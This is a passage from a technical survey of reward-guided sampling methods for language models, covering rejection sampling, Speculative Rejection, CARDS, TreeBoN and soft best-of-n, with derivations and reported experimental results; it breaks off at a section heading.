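Each pass accepts at least the best remaining candidate, so the algorithm finishes within eight passes however low the true acceptance rate is. But it accepts worse candidates more often once the good ones run out. Suppose that the 64 candidates consist of 48 with reward 0.016, 13 with reward 0.164 and 3 with reward 0.820, roughly the toy model's proportions. At β = 0.25, the first pass typically accepts all 3 of the best candidates and about 3 others. The highest remaining reward is then 0.164, so the second pass accepts candidates with that reward every time and those with the lowest reward 55% of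 the time, until it has filled the last places. The best responses make up 3 of the final 8, or 38%, while the tilted policy gives them 53%.

The two pool sizes also cap how far the method can tilt. For any set of responses A, the pool contains 64 × π(A) candidates from A on average, so a response picked at random from the 8 accepted ones is in A with probability at most 64 × π(A)/8. No response can therefore have a density ratio above 8. For the normal rewards at β = 0.5, where the tilted policy's density ratio reaches 410, this cap alone keeps the output at a total variation distance of at least 0.31 from the tilted policy.

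Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm samples from the tilted policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity, which removes both problems. Their implementation also departs from the base policy by sampling candidates with a token-level temperature of 0.7 and considering only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Even with infinitely many candidates, it would therefore tilt this sharpened distribution rather than the model's own.

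The experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model as the base policy and an 11-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of responses. The reward was the log-odds that the larger model would rank a response above a baseline response. At β = 0.5, each extra unit of log-odds multiplies a response's weight by 7.4. Liu and colleagues paired up the accepted responses, used the larger model to label the better one in each pair, and trained the policy on the pairs. They compared this with training on existing human preference data and with training on pairs sampled from the base policy without rejection. The results below use the *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) loss.

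| Source of training pairs | Summaries: win rate, AI judge | Dialogue: win rate, AI judge | Summaries: raters' favourite | Dialogue: raters' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human preference data | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| Base-policy samples | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| Rejection-sampled responses | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

The win rates are against reference responses, and the human raters chose the best of the three models' outputs. Rejection sampling had the best result in every column. For dialogue, though, the AI judge's scores suggest that most of the improvement came from using the model's own responses with fresh labels. This added 15.6 percentage points, and rejection sampling added another 1.4. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the two dialogue gains were 14.0 and 3.5 points.

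Liu and colleagues tried β = 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summaries and got the best win rate at 0.5. Setting β = 0 keeps the 8 highest-scoring candidates, so some randomness in the selection helped. They measured this with the same reward model that had selected the responses, so the result is not independent evidence about quality. Training on all 64 candidates did not close the gap either, giving a win rate of 68.8% with the AI judge, or 71.1% with a tournament that matched winners against each other. All these experiments test the trained model, and a sampler could produce useful training pairs without being close to the tilted policy.

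### Lowering the temperature in stages

Xiong and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of candidates and a low acceptance rate, RSO's samples may be a poor approximation to the tilted policy. They propose to approach it through a series of temperatures, β_1 > β_2 > … > β_k = β. The first stage starts from the base policy, which corresponds to an infinite temperature. Stage i draws from the tilted policy at β_{i−1} and accepts with probability

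exp( (r − r_max) × (1/β_i − 1/β_{i−1}) ).

The exponent is right because the density ratio between neighbouring tilted policies is proportional to exp(r × (1/β_i − 1/β_{i−1})), and dividing it by its largest value gives the formula above. Write a(β) for the acceptance rate of ordinary exact sampling at temperature β. The acceptance rate of stage i is then a(β_i)/a(β_{i−1}), and the product over all stages is

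[a(β_1)/1] × [a(β_2)/a(β_1)] × … × [a(β_k)/a(β_{k−1})] = a(β).

With suitable temperatures, each of the k stages has acceptance rate a(β)^(1/k). In Xiong and colleagues' example, the overall acceptance rate is 0.00004, so with 11 stages, each accepts about 40% of its draws.

How much staging helps depends on the temperatures. For the normal rewards at β = 0.1, exact sampling takes about 46,000 draws. Three stages with equal steps in 1/β would need about 3,200, 7 and 2 draws per accepted response, so nearly all the difficulty would remain in the first stage. With temperatures of about 0.97, 0.38 and 0.1, each stage would need about 36 draws per accepted response.

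Staging alone does not reduce the number of base-policy draws. If the only way to draw from the tilted policy at 0.38 is to run the earlier stages, one final response needs 36 responses from stage two, each of which needs 36 from stage one, and each of those needs 36 base-policy draws, again about 46,000 in total. Staging reduces this number only when each intermediate policy is available as a model that can generate responses directly, so Xiong and colleagues combine the stages with repeated rounds of training.

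The method stops being exact at this step because the trained model q only approximates the tilted policy it replaces. The next rejection stage multiplies q(y) by the correct factor for y, which leaves q's relative errors unchanged. If q makes one response half as likely as it should be relative to another, the same error appears among the accepted responses. Each further round of training can add more error.

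Xiong and colleagues tested the staged method on a 3-billion-parameter model with a target temperature of 0.1, and used a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model to measure the true reward. The average true reward was 2.15 with DPO, 2.25 with RSO and 2.59 with the staged method. On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 1.71, 1.89 and 2.41. When GPT-4 compared the staged model with the DPO model on 100 prompts from each dataset, the staged model won 37 and lost 24 on the familiar kind of prompt, and won 35 and lost 14 on the other, with ties on the rest. But the staged model went through more rounds of training than the RSO model, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra training from that of better sampling.

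### Training the proposal

A single well-trained proposal can replace the intermediate models. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies constraints that a response either meets or fails. The target g is the base policy restricted to valid responses, and the acceptance rate a of exact sampling is the total probability of valid responses under the base policy.

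Each valid response has probability g(y) = π(y)/a, so its density ratio is 1/a. This ratio is the same for every response that g can return, so the KL divergence is simply its logarithm:

KL(g, π) = Σ g(y) log(g(y)/π(y)) = Σ g(y) log(1/a) = −log a.

With graded rewards, the shortfall from r_max increases the expected number of draws that exact sampling needs. Here every accepted response has the top score, so the shortfall is zero and the expected number of draws depends only on the KL divergence.

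Now replace the base policy with a trained proposal q and keep only its valid responses. Let a_q be the proposal's probability of producing a valid response. The output g′ gives each valid response probability q(y)/a_q, so g(y)/q(y) = [g(y)/g′(y)] × (1/a_q). Taking logarithms and averaging under g gives

KL(g, q) = KL(g, g′) + log(1/a_q).

The first term on the right is the output's error, and the second measures how much sampling is needed. Neither can be negative, so training q to make KL(g, q) small limits both. Kim and colleagues call the resulting method GUARD. Every response it returns meets the constraint, but the relative probabilities of valid responses come from q rather than the base policy.

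Rejection would be unnecessary if q equaled g, but ordinary fine-tuning cannot achieve this because it never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. Kim and colleagues also prove a more general limit, that unless P = NP, there are constraints for which no efficient token-by-token model matches g. Their proof uses a base policy that writes a logic problem followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that checks the solution. A model that matched g would start only with solvable problems, so one could tell whether a problem has a solution from the probability the model gave it. No efficient method can do this for every problem unless P = NP.

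Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain a proposal. Prompting the model to respect the constraint needs no training. Supervised fine-tuning uses valid responses from the base policy, which are scarce when the constraint is hard to satisfy. Distributional policy gradient samples from the current proposal and raises the probability of each valid response in proportion to g(y)/q(y), so it has more valid responses to train on as the proposal improves. The best results came from applying this last method to a model already trained on prompted responses.

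In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". Training raised the acceptance rate from the base model's 0.0023 to 0.416. The KL divergence of the target from the output was 0.633 nats, compared with 6.06 nats for simply forcing the word in as the last token if it had not already appeared. In the other test, a GPT-2 model had to give stories with a negative opening a very positive last sentence, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

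Prompting alone also gave a high acceptance rate for "amazing", but it distorted the output much more. The word tended to appear near the beginning, and the texts were more alike, scoring 0.438 on a measure of shared word pairs, compared with 0.315 for exact samples and 0.342 for the trained proposal.

Training for "amazing" used 800,000 draws and reduced the draws needed per accepted response from 435 to about 2.4. Counting draws alone, this reduction offsets the training after roughly 1,850 accepted responses, which is few for a fixed constraint in constant use but many for one that a user needs once.

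Rejection sampling can correct the proposal's remaining bias, because the base model π and the proposal q both assign a probability to any finished response. The sampler accepts a valid response with probability proportional to π(y)/q(y), or to π(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y) for a graded reward. The largest value of this ratio is generally unknown, so the sampler again needs a cap. Eikema and colleagues tested a trained proposal with a capped sampler on a GPT-2 model that writes biographies. The target was a tilted policy that writes only about scientists, half of them women. The base model wrote about a woman scientist 0.14% of the time.

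| Sampler | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained proposal alone | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| With a cap that accepts 1 draw in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| With a cap that accepts 1 draw in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

When the sampler accepted one draw in ten, the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27, although the percentages were already close to their goals. A poor proposal can leave large errors even at very low acceptance rates. When Eikema and colleagues generated paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back, accepting one draw in 100,000 still left distances of 0.20 and 0.42 for two of the three sentences they tried.

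Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, describe a sampler that produces only valid responses, so it never has to reject invalid ones. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files that follow a formal grammar, and only 2 of 500 ordinary samples did. Blocking every token that would break the grammar makes each output valid but distorts the probabilities, because the model samples early tokens without accounting for what the grammar will forbid later. Their sampler starts with an output generated this way, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest under the same restriction. It then accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares the two versions' probabilities under the base policy and corrects for how likely each was to be proposed.

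Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' sampler can stop after any number of steps and return a valid response, and it doesn't need a maximum density ratio. Its distribution gets steadily closer to the target but reaches it only in the limit. Kim and colleagues had found a similar method very slow, but each step of that method required a full round of rejection sampling to find a valid proposal. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid those rounds, and their samples came closer to the target in KL divergence than those of earlier grammar-based methods. When used as starting inputs for automated software testing, the samples also reached more of the program's code.

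## Halting weak responses before they finish, 2024

The samplers described so far finish every response before deciding whether to keep it, so they discard most of the text they generate. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) proposed Speculative Rejection, a sampler that scores unfinished responses and halts the weakest. Like best-of-n, it aims for the highest reward rather than a sample from the tilted policy. A stricter halting rule can save tokens in exact rejection sampling without changing its output.

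### A batch that shrinks as its responses grow

For each unfinished response, a language model keeps a key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. A batch therefore needs memory roughly proportional to the number of responses times their current length. In best-of-n, n must be small enough for all the finished responses to fit in memory, so most of the memory is empty early on. Much of the GPU's computing capacity is also idle, because with a small batch the GPU spends most of each step moving data rather than calculating.

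Speculative Rejection fills this space with extra responses and removes them as the space runs out.

1. Start a batch far too large to finish, for example 5,000 responses.
2. Generate tokens until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score every response as it stands with the reward model, and halt the lowest-scoring fraction α.
4. Continue with the survivors, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the memory fills up.
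5. Return the finished response with the highest reward.

As a simplified example, suppose the memory holds 120 responses of full length L, α is 0.5, and the batch starts with 3,840 responses. The memory first fills when they are L/32 tokens long. Halting half of them frees half the memory, and the other 1,920 fill it again at L/16. After five cuts, 120 responses are left to reach full length. The first stage generates as many tokens as 120 full responses, and each of the five later stages refills half the memory, adding the equivalent of 60 more. The total is equivalent to 420 full responses, about a ninth of what best-of-3840 generates, and it all fits on one GPU.

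If the partial scores ranked the responses perfectly, the sampler would return the same response as best-of-3840. If the scores were uninformative, the 120 surviving responses would be a random selection, and the sampler would do no better than best-of-120 while generating 3.5 times as many tokens.

With a smaller α, cuts are more frequent but each removes fewer responses. Sun and colleagues found that this raised the final reward but took slightly longer, partly because the reward model has to score the unfinished responses more often. With α = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

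### The evidence for Speculative Rejection

To motivate the method, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the highest final reward had scored 2.92 at 256 tokens. Halting every response below that score at that point would have kept the best one and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. But nobody can know this cutoff in advance, because it depends on which response turns out best.

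The saving also depends on response length. A cut at 256 tokens can save 85.5% only if the responses still running at that point average at least 1,766 tokens. If every response were 400 tokens long, the same cut could save at most 36%.

The main experiments used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing assistants. Speculative Rejection ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, on which best-of-n could finish at most 120 responses in a batch. Sun and colleagues then repeatedly doubled n for best-of-n, up to 3,840, counting one more GPU for every 120 responses. With Llama-3-8B as the base policy and a Mistral-7B reward model, best-of-n would need between 16 and 32 GPUs, or an n between 1,920 and 3,840, to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached.

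That comparison uses the reward model's own scores. As a separate check, GPT-4-Turbo compared the responses with those of best-of-120. The win rates below are for responses chosen by a different reward model, ArmoRM.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-1920 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
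| Best-of-3840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection (α = 0.5) | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

On Mistral-7B, best-of-3840 stays ahead of Speculative Rejection, which falls between best-of-960 and best-of-1920, the equivalent of 8 to 16 GPUs. The gain is smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's shorter responses, which fill the memory less often and so lead to fewer cuts.

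The Llama-3-8B result is puzzling because Speculative Rejection approximates best-of-n with a large n, yet it beats best-of-3840 by 14 points on a model where raising n beyond 480 made almost no difference. Higher reward alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, but a win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of up to 5 points, so chance could more easily explain the Mistral-7B gap than the 14-point one.

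Another weakness of the speed comparison is that Speculative Rejection ran on a purpose-built inference system that reserves its memory in advance, while the best-of-n baseline used the standard generation routine in the Hugging Face library. A second experiment shows how much this can matter. Its reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which needs no reward model. On Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection finished in less than half the time of best-of-120 on the same kind of GPU, although it started with a much larger batch. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this speedup to inefficient attention code in the Hugging Face library. On Llama-3-8B the two methods took about the same time, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct Speculative Rejection took more than twice as long as best-of-120.

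### What halting can lose

Developers usually train reward models on finished responses, so their scores for partial responses may be unreliable. Even a perfect judge of unfinished text could not predict every continuation, so early halting discards responses that start badly but would have improved later.

How often early halting keeps the eventual best response depends on the correlation between partial and final scores. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, halting the lower half of 1,000 responses keeps the best one about 97% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and about 75% of the time with a correlation of 0.2. Severe cuts are much riskier. With a correlation of 0.5, a single cut that leaves only the top 1 in 32 keeps the best response about 39% of the time.

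The correlation between a response's partial and final scores is weakest at the first cut, when the responses are shortest. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, use a simple model in which every token adds an independent random amount to the reward, so the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L). In the example with 3,840 responses, the first cut comes at L/32 tokens, where the correlation is 0.18, and it removes the eventual best response about a quarter of the time. The loss in reward is usually small, because even a random cut would only turn best-of-3840 into best-of-1920.

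If two responses have the same base probability and the same final reward, Speculative Rejection is less likely to keep the one with the weaker opening. The best-of-n distribution and the tilted policy both make two such responses equally likely, so the output of Speculative Rejection follows neither.

The output can still move only a limited distance from the base policy. Finishing the halted responses and then discarding them would give the same result, so the sampler in effect returns one of b draws from the base policy, where b is the initial batch size. No response can therefore be more than b times as likely as it is under the base policy, and KL(output, base) is at most log b, or about 8.5 nats for a batch of 5,000.

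### Pruning that keeps the sampler exact

Exact rejection sampling accepts a response when a uniform random number u is at most exp((r − r_max)/β). Taking logarithms turns this into a pass mark for the reward:

accept if r ≥ r_max + β log u.

Since u does not depend on the response, the sampler can draw it first and compute the minimum reward for acceptance before generating any tokens. It can then stop generating a response as soon as no continuation could reach that minimum. The sampler would have rejected these responses anyway, so the output still follows the tilted policy exactly.

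Half of the pass marks lie within 0.69β of r_max, and 95% lie within 3β. A response that can no longer score within 3β of r_max will therefore miss its pass mark at least 95% of the time.

In the earlier coin example, the reward is the number of heads in 100 tosses and the target coin lands heads 70% of the time. A sequence that already contains four tails can reach at most 96 heads, which is below the pass mark 97% of the time. On average, the sampler can abandon a sequence after 3.5 tosses instead of completing all 100. This cuts the tosses per draw by a factor of about 29 but leaves the acceptance rate, and so the enormous number of draws, unchanged.

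The halting rule needs a proven upper limit on the final reward. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide one, because later text could always raise the reward of a response that starts badly. Useful limits exist when the reward is a sum with a known maximum per token, as in the coin example, or when the response has already broken a requirement in a way that no continuation can fix, such as by using a banned word.

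A statistical limit can replace a proven one if some error is acceptable. Let e(y) be the probability that the sampler abandons y when y would have passed. The output distribution is then proportional to π_β(y)(1 − e(y)), and its total variation distance from the tilted policy π_β is at most the average of e(y) under π_β. If the sampler abandons 1% of the responses that would have passed, the distance is at most 0.01. Speculative Rejection has no comparable guarantee, because its cutoff depends on the other responses in the batch and not on a pass mark.

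### Rejecting a segment at a time

Abandoning a response early still throws away everything written so far. In the coin example, a sampler can avoid this by testing each toss separately. It always accepts heads, accepts tails with probability 3/7, and repeats only the rejected toss. This produces an exact sample with about 140 tosses in total.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, apply the same idea to text. Their sampler, CARDS, generates a short segment, scores the response so far, and accepts or rejects the segment by the capped rule of quasi-rejection sampling, with a threshold in place of the cap b. The threshold rises as the response gets longer. After a rejection, CARDS regenerates only that segment. A segment ends where the model's uncertainty about the next token becomes high, which tends to happen between units of meaning.

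With Llama-7B as the base policy, CARDS took 75.8 minutes to generate 100 responses, compared with 234.7 for best-of-20 and 224.3 for rejection sampling on whole responses. With Mistral-7B, CARDS took 48.4 minutes and best-of-20 took 236.7. The average reward on Mistral-7B was 12.49 with CARDS and 7.61 with best-of-20, but CARDS had used the same reward model to choose the segments. GPT-4's ratings of the responses were only slightly higher with CARDS, at 7.65 compared with 7.45.

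CARDS does not sample from the tilted policy, although its acceptance rule resembles the exact one. The opening of a text influences everything after it, unlike a coin toss, which has no effect on later tosses. The exact weight for a segment, as for a single token, is the average of exp(r/β) over all possible completions, but CARDS uses exp(r/β) at the current score.

Li and colleagues argue that the reward model's score for a well-chosen prefix approximates the average final reward. Even if this approximation were exact, Jensen's inequality implies that prefixes with widely varying outcomes would get too little weight. For example, the method would too rarely sample a prefix that usually leads to a mediocre response but occasionally to a superb one.

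### Whether early scores can be trusted

Published evidence conflicts on whether partial scores predict final scores. Sun and colleagues found positive correlations between the two across 100 prompts. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports correlations that rise steadily with length on 50 prompts. But in *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found barely any correlation between the score a third of the way through a response and the final score. Qiu also co-wrote the Speculative Rejection paper.

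The negative result comes from responses of at most 192 tokens to a single prompt. Qiu and colleagues' other examples suggest a cause. In one response, which explained how to estimate variance, the reward fell by 6.13 at the sentence that introduced a formula and rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the response began to define the symbols. A cut between those two sentences would have penalised the response because its explanation had not yet appeared. Li and colleagues likewise found a much stronger correlation when they scored prefixes at the end of a segment than at a fixed length, although this helped only slightly in Qiu and colleagues' test.

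TreeBoN scores unfinished text by comparing a DPO-trained model with the model before that training. It divides the log ratio of their probabilities for each token by the token's position, then adds up the results. At each of three cuts, the sampler halts all but the best quarter of the unfinished responses and starts four new continuations from each one it keeps, so the batch stays the same size. Branching also raises the limit on the density ratio. With 128 roots, the limit rises from 128 to 8,192 because the tree has 128 × 4³ = 8,192 possible endings.

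GPT-4 compared responses from TreeBoN and best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm prompts, with both methods generating the same number of tokens. The table also shows results for the tree with an ordinary reward model and for the unweighted DPO score without a tree.

| Method | Up to 192 tokens | Up to 384 tokens | Up to 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBoN | 63.6% | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| Tree with an ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
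| Best-of-128 with the DPO score | 64.9% | 51.3% | 39.3% |

With an ordinary reward model, the tree is barely better than best-of-n, which supports Qiu and colleagues' doubts about such scores. At 192 tokens, the DPO score does just as well without the tree, so the improvement there comes from changing the score. The tree and the DPO score together clearly beat either one alone only at 384 tokens, and the advantage nearly disappears by 768 tokens.

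Qiu and colleagues also tested Speculative Rejection and CARDS against best-of-16, using about the same number of tokens. Speculative Rejection won 49.7% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 48.8% at 384, and CARDS won 51.0% and 49.7%. The test could show little about Speculative Rejection, which started with 19 responses and halted 30% of them, leaving about 13. With the reward model as judge, its win rate against best-of-16 would be about 45% if the partial scores were useless and about 54% if they were perfect, a narrow range given the standard error of 2.9 points. The test also left out the very large starting batch, which is the main source of the method's advantage.

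### Scorers built for unfinished responses

Ordinary reward models were not made to score partial responses, so later methods train or choose scorers suited to the task. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model on both partial and complete responses so that its scores for the two agree.

In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on whole and truncated responses so that the model generating a response could also predict whether it would do better by starting over. The prediction takes one extra token and reuses the key–value cache, while a separate reward model would have to process the response from the beginning. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures win rates against GPT-4, choosing among 16 full responses scored 33.8%, up from 21.2% for a single response. Halting 12 of the 16 after 128 tokens scored 33.2% and reduced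 the average number of tokens per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220. This is better evidence for halting than the win rates of Speculative Rejection, because the full and pruned samplers share the same model, scorer and number of starting responses.

In *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) select a response without a trained scorer. Their sampler waits until all the responses differ, compares their internal activations over the next 20 tokens, and keeps only the response whose activations are most like the others'. They calculate that, for ten or more responses, this saves over 90% of the memory that best-of-n needs beyond the model itself, and they measured a running time nearly 50% shorter. Because the method treats agreement between responses as a sign of correctness, it cannot replace a reward model when the aim is to find a rare response that is much better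 than the rest.

For mathematics, Cheshmi and colleagues use process reward models, which score individual steps of a solution. An ordinary search generates a complete step for each of several partial solutions, scores them and continues from the best. Their version scores each step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completes only the most promising ones. At 32 tokens, the correlation between the partial score and the score of the completed step was already 0.78. Under their √(τ/L) model, however, that figure implies steps of about 53 tokens, so the first 32 would be more than half of the step. Predicting the score of one step is also easier than predicting that of a whole solution.

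Cheshmi and colleagues report 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of performance, but their accuracy figures are less uniform. These figures are for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

| Model and number of partial solutions | No early halting | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
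| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 43.1% | 42.1% | 42.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 51.4% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 56.8% |

Early halting lowered accuracy in every Llama setting shown and raised it in most Qwen ones. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that Qwen writes longer, more exploratory solutions, so there are more dead ends to remove. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of discarding the best of N partial solutions is at most (N − 1) exp(−Δ²/4σ²), where Δ is the smallest expected gap in partial score between the best solution and any other, and σ measures the noise. The bound is of little use when another solution's expected partial score is close to the best one's, because Δ is then close to zero.

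*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (January 2026) classes Speculative Rejection and Wang and colleagues' method as "depth pruning", which shortens responses, rather than "breadth pruning", which draws fewer of them. The most recent depth-pruning methods are for reasoning models, whose solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to recognise unpromising openings, on the grounds that a solution with a flawed start rarely recovers. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trains a small scorer on the model's internal activations at the end of each step, because a model's stated confidence can be high even when it is wrong. On one competition problem, incorrect solutions averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300, so halting an incorrect solution saves more tokens than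 halting a typical one.

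## Soft best-of-n and how closely it matches the tilted policy, 2024 to 2025

Exact rejection sampling produces samples from the tilted policy, but the number of draws it needs can't be known in advance. Soft best-of-n fixes the number of draws at n, so it only approximates the tilted policy.

1. Draw n responses y_1, …, y_n from the base policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return y_i with probability exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β).

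The sampler needs neither Z nor r_max, because constant factors in the weights cancel. With n = 1, it returns a draw from the base policy. The same is true for any n as β goes to infinity, because the weights become equal. As β goes to zero, the sampler becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n goes to infinity with β fixed, its output distribution approaches the tilted policy.

Aminian and colleagues derive the third step by choosing selection probabilities p_1, …, p_n for the batch that maximise Σ p_i r(y_i) + β H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i is the entropy. Since H(p) = log n − KL(p, uniform), this is the same objective that defines the tilted policy, with the n draws as the only possible responses and equal base probabilities. Soft best-of-n solves this smaller problem exactly, so its only error comes from approximating the base policy with n draws.

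### Origins

Statisticians know soft best-of-n as sampling-importance resampling. Malefaki and Iliopoulos (2018), in *On convergence of importance sampling and other properly weighted samples*, credit Rubin (1987) with the method and Smith and Gelfand (1992) with a proof that it converges to the target. The usual version draws a large pool and picks many items from it with replacement, while soft best-of-n picks one response per pool. Anyone who wants several independent responses needs a fresh pool for each, because two picks from one pool can be the same response.

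Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, applied soft best-of-n to language models. Instead of a separate reward model, they used a probe, a linear function of the base model's internal activations, which took seconds to train. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, their best probe gave 17% higher accuracy than the base model, Code-LLaMA-7B. They proved that the distribution of outputs approaches the tilted policy as n grows, and presented soft best-of-n as a way to approximate rejection sampling in a predictable running time.

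Li and colleagues give the expected number of draws for rejection sampling as M, an upper bound on exp(r/β), but the correct number is M/Z. In the three-response toy model at β = 0.25, the smallest valid M is 26.6, and rejection sampling with that M takes 10.6 draws on average.

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues named soft best-of-n in May 2025 and analysed how far its output is from the tilted policy when n is finite.

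### Best-of-n with noisy rewards

Soft best-of-n can also be implemented as ordinary best-of-n with random noise added to the rewards. For each response y_i, the sampler draws a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes G_i = −log(−log u_i), which follows the Gumbel distribution. It then returns the response with the largest r(y_i)/β + G_i.

To see why this works, let E_i = −log u_i, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that G_i = −log E_i. The response with the largest r(y_i)/β − log E_i is the one with the smallest E_i / exp(r(y_i)/β), which is exponentially distributed with rate exp(r(y_i)/β). Among independent exponential variables, the probability that a given one is smallest is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the selection probability in step 3.

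β sets the scale of the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.28β in units of reward. When two responses' rewards differ by β, the worse one has the higher noisy reward 27% of the time. Adding noise also lets a sampler process responses as they arrive, storing only the one with the highest noisy reward so far.

Exact rejection sampling, like soft best-of-n, adds noise to r/β. It accepts a draw when r ≥ r_max + β log u, which is equivalent to r/β + E ≥ r_max/β, where E = −log u. Exact sampling compares the noisy value with a fixed threshold, while soft best-of-n compares it with the noisy values of the other draws.

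### The output distribution

Let π_n be the distribution of the returned response. All n positions in the batch are alike, so π_n(y) is n times the chance that the first draw is y and the sampler selects it:

π_n(y) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β) × E[ n / ( exp(r(y)/β) + Σ exp(r(Y_i)/β) ) ],

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 draws Y_i. Write ω(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z for the density ratio of the tilted policy to the base policy. Dividing by π_β(y) gives

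π_n(y) / π_β(y) = E[1/S], where S = ( ω(y) + Σ ω(Y_i) ) / n.

This ratio falls as ω(y) rises, so soft best-of-n puts too little probability on the highest-scoring responses and too much on the lowest-scoring ones. Its average reward never exceeds the tilted policy's.

The average of S is 1 + (ω(y) − 1)/n, and the average of 1/S is at least 1 divided by the average of S (Jensen's inequality). Hence

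π_n(y) ≥ π_β(y) / ( 1 + (ω(y) − 1)/n ).

The largest density ratio is 1/a, which is also the expected number of draws for exact sampling. When n is at least 1/a, soft best-of-n therefore gives every response more than half of its tilted probability.

In the toy model at β = 0.25, soft best-of-10 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.485, 0.220 and 0.295, while the tilted policy gives them 0.318, 0.153 and 0.529. The total variation distance is 0.234. Exact rejection sampling has no error and takes 10.6 draws on average, so fixing the number of draws at 10 introduces this error while saving only 0.6 draws on average.

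### Upper bounds on the error

The inequality for π_n(y) leads directly to the main bound of Mayrink Verdun and colleagues. Put it into the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n, and then use the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

KL(π_β, π_n) ≤ E_{π_β}[ log(1 + (ω − 1)/n) ] ≤ log(1 + V/n).

Here V = E_{π_β}[ω] − 1 = E_π[ω²] − 1, which is the squared coefficient of variation of exp(r/β) under the base policy (its variance divided by its squared mean). V is also the chi-square divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy.

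If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a limit on V that depends only on β. Write c = exp(1/β), so that exp(r/β) lies between 1 and c, and let μ be its mean. An inequality of Bhatia and Davis limits the variance to (c − μ)(μ − 1). Dividing by μ² and choosing the worst μ, which is 2c/(c + 1), gives

V ≤ (c − 1)² / (4c) < (c − 1)/4.

Since log(1 + V/n) ≤ V/n, an error of at most ε is certain when

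n ≥ (exp(1/β) − 1) / (4ε).

For ε = 0.01 nats, this requires 43 draws at β = 1, about 1,340 at β = 0.25 and about 551,000 at β = 0.1. The last figure is for the worst possible reward distribution. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, V is about 4 at β = 0.1, and the first bound gives about 400 draws. When 5% of responses have reward 1 and the rest have 0, V is about 19 and the bound gives about 1,900.

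The average reward has a bound of its own. For non-negative rewards, the inequality for π_n(y) with ω replaced by its maximum, 1/a, gives

( E_{π_β}[r] − E_{π_n}[r] ) / E_{π_β}[r] ≤ (1/a − 1) / (1/a − 1 + n).

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues state this bound for rewards between 0 and 1, with exp(1/β)/Z in place of 1/a. The two expressions are equal when the best response scores 1. In the toy model with ten draws, the bound guarantees at least 51% of the tilted policy's average reward, and soft best-of-10 gets 62%. The percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, so the guarantee is most informative when the worst response scores 0.

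### How fast the error really falls

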